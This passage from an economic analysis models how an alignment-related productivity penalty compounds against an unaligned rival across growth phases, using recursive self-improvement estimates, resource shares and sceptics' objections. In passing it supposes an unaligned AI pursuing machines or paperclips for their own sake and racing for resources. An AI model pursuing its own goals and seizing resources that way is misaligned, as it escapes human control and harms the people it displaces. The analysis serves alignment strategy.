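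Such evidence does not rule out accelerating growth. The Foundation for American Innovation's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023), an essay sceptical of the idea, describes a calculation that Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu based on Bloom's results. They took a return to research of 0.32, meaning that 1% more research effort eventually raises technology by 0.32%. If machines do all the research, the loop gain between capital and research is 0.32/(1 − α), which exceeds 1 once α passes 0.68. So growth could accelerate even as ideas get harder to find, as long as machines also do most of the production.

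At today's α of about 1/3, the loop gain would be 0.48 even if research were fully automated. A 10% penalty on production would then eventually leave the aligned side with 74% of its rival's output. At an α of 0.6, still below the threshold, the same penalty would eventually leave it with 27%.

The essay's objection is that the return of 0.32 would fall towards zero as AI researchers multiplied, just as extra guest workers in Qatar add little because there are already so many. But those workers share limited equipment, whereas owners in Erdil and Besiroglu's model multiply the equipment too. A stronger reason for doubt is that Bloom measured research effort that grew by about 5% a year, and nobody knows whether the return would be the same if effort doubled every few months.

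AI software may give better returns than the economy as a whole. In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Tom Cunningham of METR, an organisation that measures AI abilities, and eight co-authors, including Trammell, estimated the strength of the feedback loop from three responses:

1. More research effort improves algorithms. Efficiency, measured by how little computing power a model needs to reach a given ability, has roughly tripled each year. Staff and computing power for experiments have also tripled each year, so 1% more effort goes with about 1% more efficiency.
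2. Better algorithms make models more capable. A 1% gain in efficiency adds about 0.065 points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one score.
3. More capable models speed up research. For the loop to sustain an acceleration, each extra point must raise research effort by at least 15%, because 15% × 0.065 is about 1%.

Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Opus 4.7, so switching to it from Opus 4.7 would have to make the company's research about 15% more productive. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that the actual gain has been at most about 9% per point. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when it was unclear whether AI helped programmers at all. By 2026, Anthropic's staff reported that Claude had made them four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9% per point,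 and Cunningham and colleagues think the staff probably overestimated the gain. METR's own survey of technical workers found gains of 1.4 to 2 times, and a twofold gain over the same 16 points would be about 4% per point.

These estimates also give the long-run loss from a research penalty. The table assumes that an aligned AI reduces research effort by 10% and that both sides' staff and computing power grow equally fast.

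| Research gain per capability point | Loop strength | Aligned side's algorithmic efficiency as % of rival's, in the long run |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 90% |
| 4% | 0.26 | 87% |
| 9% | 0.59 | 78% |
| 14% | 0.91 | 31% |
| Above 15% | Above 1 | Gap keeps widening |

At the estimated 9%, the loss would be about twice as large as with no feedback, but it would still be a level effect. The loss rises steeply just below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain per point has been increasing. The step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2 did.

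The threshold is also uncertain, because it depends on how fast algorithms improve. Published estimates range from 1.5-fold a year, for small models, to 10-fold a year when researchers count every stage of development. If algorithms improved 10-fold a year and research inputs still tripled, the threshold would be about 7% a point, and the estimated 9% would exceed it. If they improved 2.5-fold, the threshold would be 18%. Research inputs may also be growing faster than before. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used for internal coding by AI had grown a hundredfold in six months. Faster growth in inputs would mean a lower return on each input and a higher threshold.

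The laboratories' other figures show a clear upward trend but are hard to convert into research output. Anthropic reported that its engineers merged about eight times as many lines of code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Given the results of Demirer and colleagues, we should expect a much smaller gain in finished work. Anthropic also designed and ran its own comparison of its models with human researchers at choosing the next step in a project. Its models from 2025 made the better choice half of the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did so 64% of the time in April 2026. Forecasts differ widely. Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark gave a 60% chance that an AI system able to build its own successor would exist by the end of 2028. In August 2025, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective computing power would triple by 2029, and the median superforecaster gave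 8%.

Even a loop above the threshold might produce only a short burst of growth. Suppose that training a model involves two processes that each use half of the computing power, and AI can improve only one of them. However much AI improves that process, total efficiency can at most double, because the other still uses as much computing power as before. If hyperbolic growth stopped after one doubling, an aligned side with a 10% penalty would be only 9% behind its rival.

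Better algorithms may also need larger computers to be useful. Hans Gundlach and colleagues found that algorithmic progress has mostly helped large training runs, so new algorithms might soon stop helping a laboratory that stopped buying chips. But the pattern may exist only because researchers expected to have the chips and so concentrated on large runs. If scale does matter, software cannot improve much faster than chip factories and power plants are built, and a penalty on construction would slow research as well.

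### When land and energy run short

Owners of natural resources now receive about 5% of world income. Their share was much higher in the distant past, and there are few signs that it is rising again. Trammell and Patel expect it to rise towards 100% as technology approaches its limits and solar panels and robot factories fill the world, but they think this may be a long way off.

The share of income that resources earn determines how large the loss from a penalty can become in a fully automated economy. With a 10% penalty and a 5% resource share, the aligned side ends up with 12% of its rival's output, provided each side keeps its own land and energy. The figure is 59% if resources earn 20% of income, 81% if they earn half and almost 90% if they earn nearly everything. The level effect therefore gradually shrinks from huge to small as resources become scarcer, and most of the damage happens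 while they are still cheap.

In that period, the type of capital also matters. Trammell and Patel note that older equipment lost 5–10% of its value each year, while a study of graphics chips, which AI systems run on, found that they lost 30%. If depreciation rises from 5% to 30% and the rival still grows by 10% a year, the aligned side's shortfall in growth, τ(g + δ), rises from 1.5 percentage points a year to 4. The same inefficiency would therefore reduce the aligned side's growth more in an economy built mostly of short-lived chips than in one built of roads and dams, even if both economies grew equally fast.

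Growth could reach political limits before physical ones. Cunningham and colleagues cite *The Economist*'s count of at least 20 American data-centre projects that developers cancelled in the first three months of 2026 because of local opposition. Local opposition could slow the aligned side more than its rival if only the aligned side respects it.

Growth could also continue beyond Earth. In his essay for Forethought, Davidson notes that less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth. Capturing the rest could raise output a billionfold if raw materials did not run out first. In the constant-returns example, a billionfold expansion leaves the aligned side with 4% of its rival's capital.

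Davidson is mainly concerned with who would claim these resources, since a country that already dominated the world economy could use them to make its lead permanent. It is less clear whether a smaller lead could also grow into dominance. A country with 60% of output might get only about 60% of the resources, especially since others would see the danger and compete. Alternatively, the first to arrive might be able to shut everyone else out, or the leader might persuade others not to resist by promising to respect their sovereignty. Davidson finds a winner-takes-all race plausible but leaves the question open.

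If resources were divided in proportion to capital, an aligned side with half its rival's capital would get a third of them. It would get a fifth if shares were proportional to the square of each side's capital, and nothing in a winner-takes-all race. Under the same three rules, an aligned side with 96% of all capital would get 96%, 99.8% or everything. Under diminishing returns, a two-week pause has almost no effect after a few decades, but if it came just before a winner-takes-all race between two equal sides, it could decide which side gets all the resources.

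### The case against explosive growth

Many economists doubt that AI will accelerate growth very much. In a 2021 report, Davidson defined explosive growth as 30% a year. Benjamin Jones, who worked with Aghion on the 2019 chapter about AI and growth, reviewed the report in *Comments on “Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?”* and thought 30% very unlikely.

Jones first questioned Davidson's argument that growth could rise tenfold again because it had done so before, from 0.3% to 3% a year. He said the ratio depends on the early growth rate, which is tiny and uncertain. If that rate was 0.03%, growth rose a hundredfold. In his view, we can only be confident that growth rose by about three percentage points. Davidson agreed that this weakened his argument, but pointed out that an economist in 1600 could have used the same reasoning to dismiss 3% growth.

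Jones also thought that people and infrastructure could not adapt quickly enough. At 30% a year, an economy doubles in less than three years, which would mean repeatedly scrapping and replacing most equipment while its owners and workers resisted. Davidson answered that much growth could happen without new infrastructure. If everyone in the world could consume what people with $1 million a year consume now, average income would rise a hundredfold, which takes 18 years at 30%. Jones did not think this answered his objection. Poor countries already fail to use existing technology because of corruption, conflict and weak property rights, and he saw no argument that AI would solve those problems.

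Jones's main objection was that bottlenecks would limit growth. In 2018 an Illinois farmer harvested 3.5 million pounds of corn in 12 hours with one machine, yet farming has shrunk from about half of American output to a couple of percent because its products became cheap. Work we remain bad at, such as fixing a broken limb, takes up a growing share of the economy. Jones calculated that if AI became infinitely productive at half of all tasks, income would rise by only 50%. Davidson, using an elasticity of substitution between tasks of 2/3, got a fourfold rise.

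Neither figure seems to allow for people moving to the remaining tasks. If people did all the tasks before and can switch freely, output at least doubles even when one task cannot replace another, because the same workforce has half as much to do. With Davidson's elasticity, output rises eightfold. Whether growth stops at 1.5 or 8 times the old level of output, the economy is still a Solow economy, so the penalty causes a level effect.

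Jones also raised the possibility that returns to capital would diminish even if machines could do every task. More self-driving cars, for example, would not get anyone to work faster and might worsen traffic. Only a new invention, such as a much faster vehicle, would help, and inventions may have to wait for slow experiments. This is a good argument about living standards, but it is weaker for the production of chips and robots, where a second factory roughly doubles output.

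Jones's remark that machine learning was nowhere near taking over general cognitive work has aged, since AI now writes much of the code at the companies that develop it. But the gap between coding and releases is what his bottleneck argument would predict. He also conceded that 30% growth for about a decade was more plausible than 30% for a century, which would multiply income by 250 billion.

The Foundation for American Innovation essay agrees that AI will speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but argues that the acceleration will be temporary. One of its objections is that the AK model needs α to equal exactly 1, because diminishing returns eventually set in at any lower value. That is correct, but with an α of 0.99, a penalty would still look like a growth effect for more than a century.

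Another objection is that if owners spent all their income on building more capital, output would outrun consumer demand and profits would collapse. But an AI that wants machines or paperclips for their own sake does not need human buyers. The objection is stronger against a forecast that companies serving ordinary households will grow at 30% a year.

A slow-growing economy can still have a compounding penalty, as the AK example with 2.5% growth did. The sceptics' arguments are reassuring about the penalty only if they are right that people, or some resource that each side owns and cannot make more of, will continue to limit production.

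### A possible sequence of phases

An economy could go through several kinds of growth in turn. The evidence on coding, supply chains and research suggests that returns to capital still diminish. Research feedback might then make growth accelerate for a time. If machines came to run whole supply chains, capital could drive growth at a roughly constant rate until land and energy ran short.

The order is not certain, and the economy could get stuck before capital takes over. Edhan and Hellman note that workers' savings help to pay for automation. If automation reduces wages too quickly, it can shrink those savings before the owners of machines earn enough to make up the difference. Investors who foresee this may reduce their reliance on workers' savings early.

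The aligned side's final position is the product of what happens in each phase:

final ratio = starting ratio × f₁ × f₂ × f₃ × f₄

The ratio is the aligned side's capital divided by its rival's, and each f is the factor by which one phase multiplies that ratio. A factor of 0.9 means the ratio falls by a tenth.

Suppose that both sides start equal in closed economies and the 10% penalty is permanent. The first phase lasts 20 years, with α = 1/3. In the second, each side's growth rate is proportional to its own capital, and the aligned side grows 10% more slowly than a rival of the same size would. This phase ends when the rival's growth has risen from 2% to 10% a year. In the third, discoveries reach both sides, so size no longer affects growth. The rival grows by 10% a year and the aligned side by 8.5% while the rival expands a thousandfold. In the last phase, natural resources earn half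 of all income, and the two sides have claimed them in proportion to their capital.

| Phase | Length | Factor | Aligned capital relative to rival's at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diminishing returns | 20 years | 0.91 | 0.91 |
| Acceleration | 40 years | 0.58 | 0.53 |
| Constant returns | 69 years | 0.35 | 0.19 |
| Limits | Until the ratio settles | 0.81 | 0.15 |

The aligned side ends with 15% as much capital as its rival, or 13% of the total. The factors are not independent, because the effect of the acceleration depends on the ratio of the two sides' capital when it begins. The acceleration would have reduced that ratio by only 29% if the two sides had entered it equal, but the aligned side entered it 9% smaller. The factor for constant returns is the same whatever the starting ratio.

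Changing one assumption can greatly change the final ratio. If diminishing returns never ended, as the sceptics expect, the ratio would settle at 0.85. If machines depreciated by 30% a year in the third phase and the rival still grew by 10%, it would end at about 0.03. If each side had kept half of all land and energy throughout, the last phase would reverse most of the earlier decline and bring the ratio back up to 0.81.

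An aligned majority does much better. Starting with 99% of the capital and workers, it would end with about 96% if discoveries also spread to both sides during the acceleration. It could end with slightly more than 99% if it formed a single economy and the unaligned side had to make all its own discoveries, because the acceleration would then favour the larger side.

The outcome of this sequence also depends heavily on when a technical solution arrives. If researchers removed the penalty at the end of the first phase, the two sides in the main example would end with a ratio of 0.67. The aligned side would still fall somewhat further behind during the acceleration because it would be smaller when the acceleration began. Removing the penalty at the end of the second phase would give a ratio of 0.53, and waiting until the end of the third would give 0.19.
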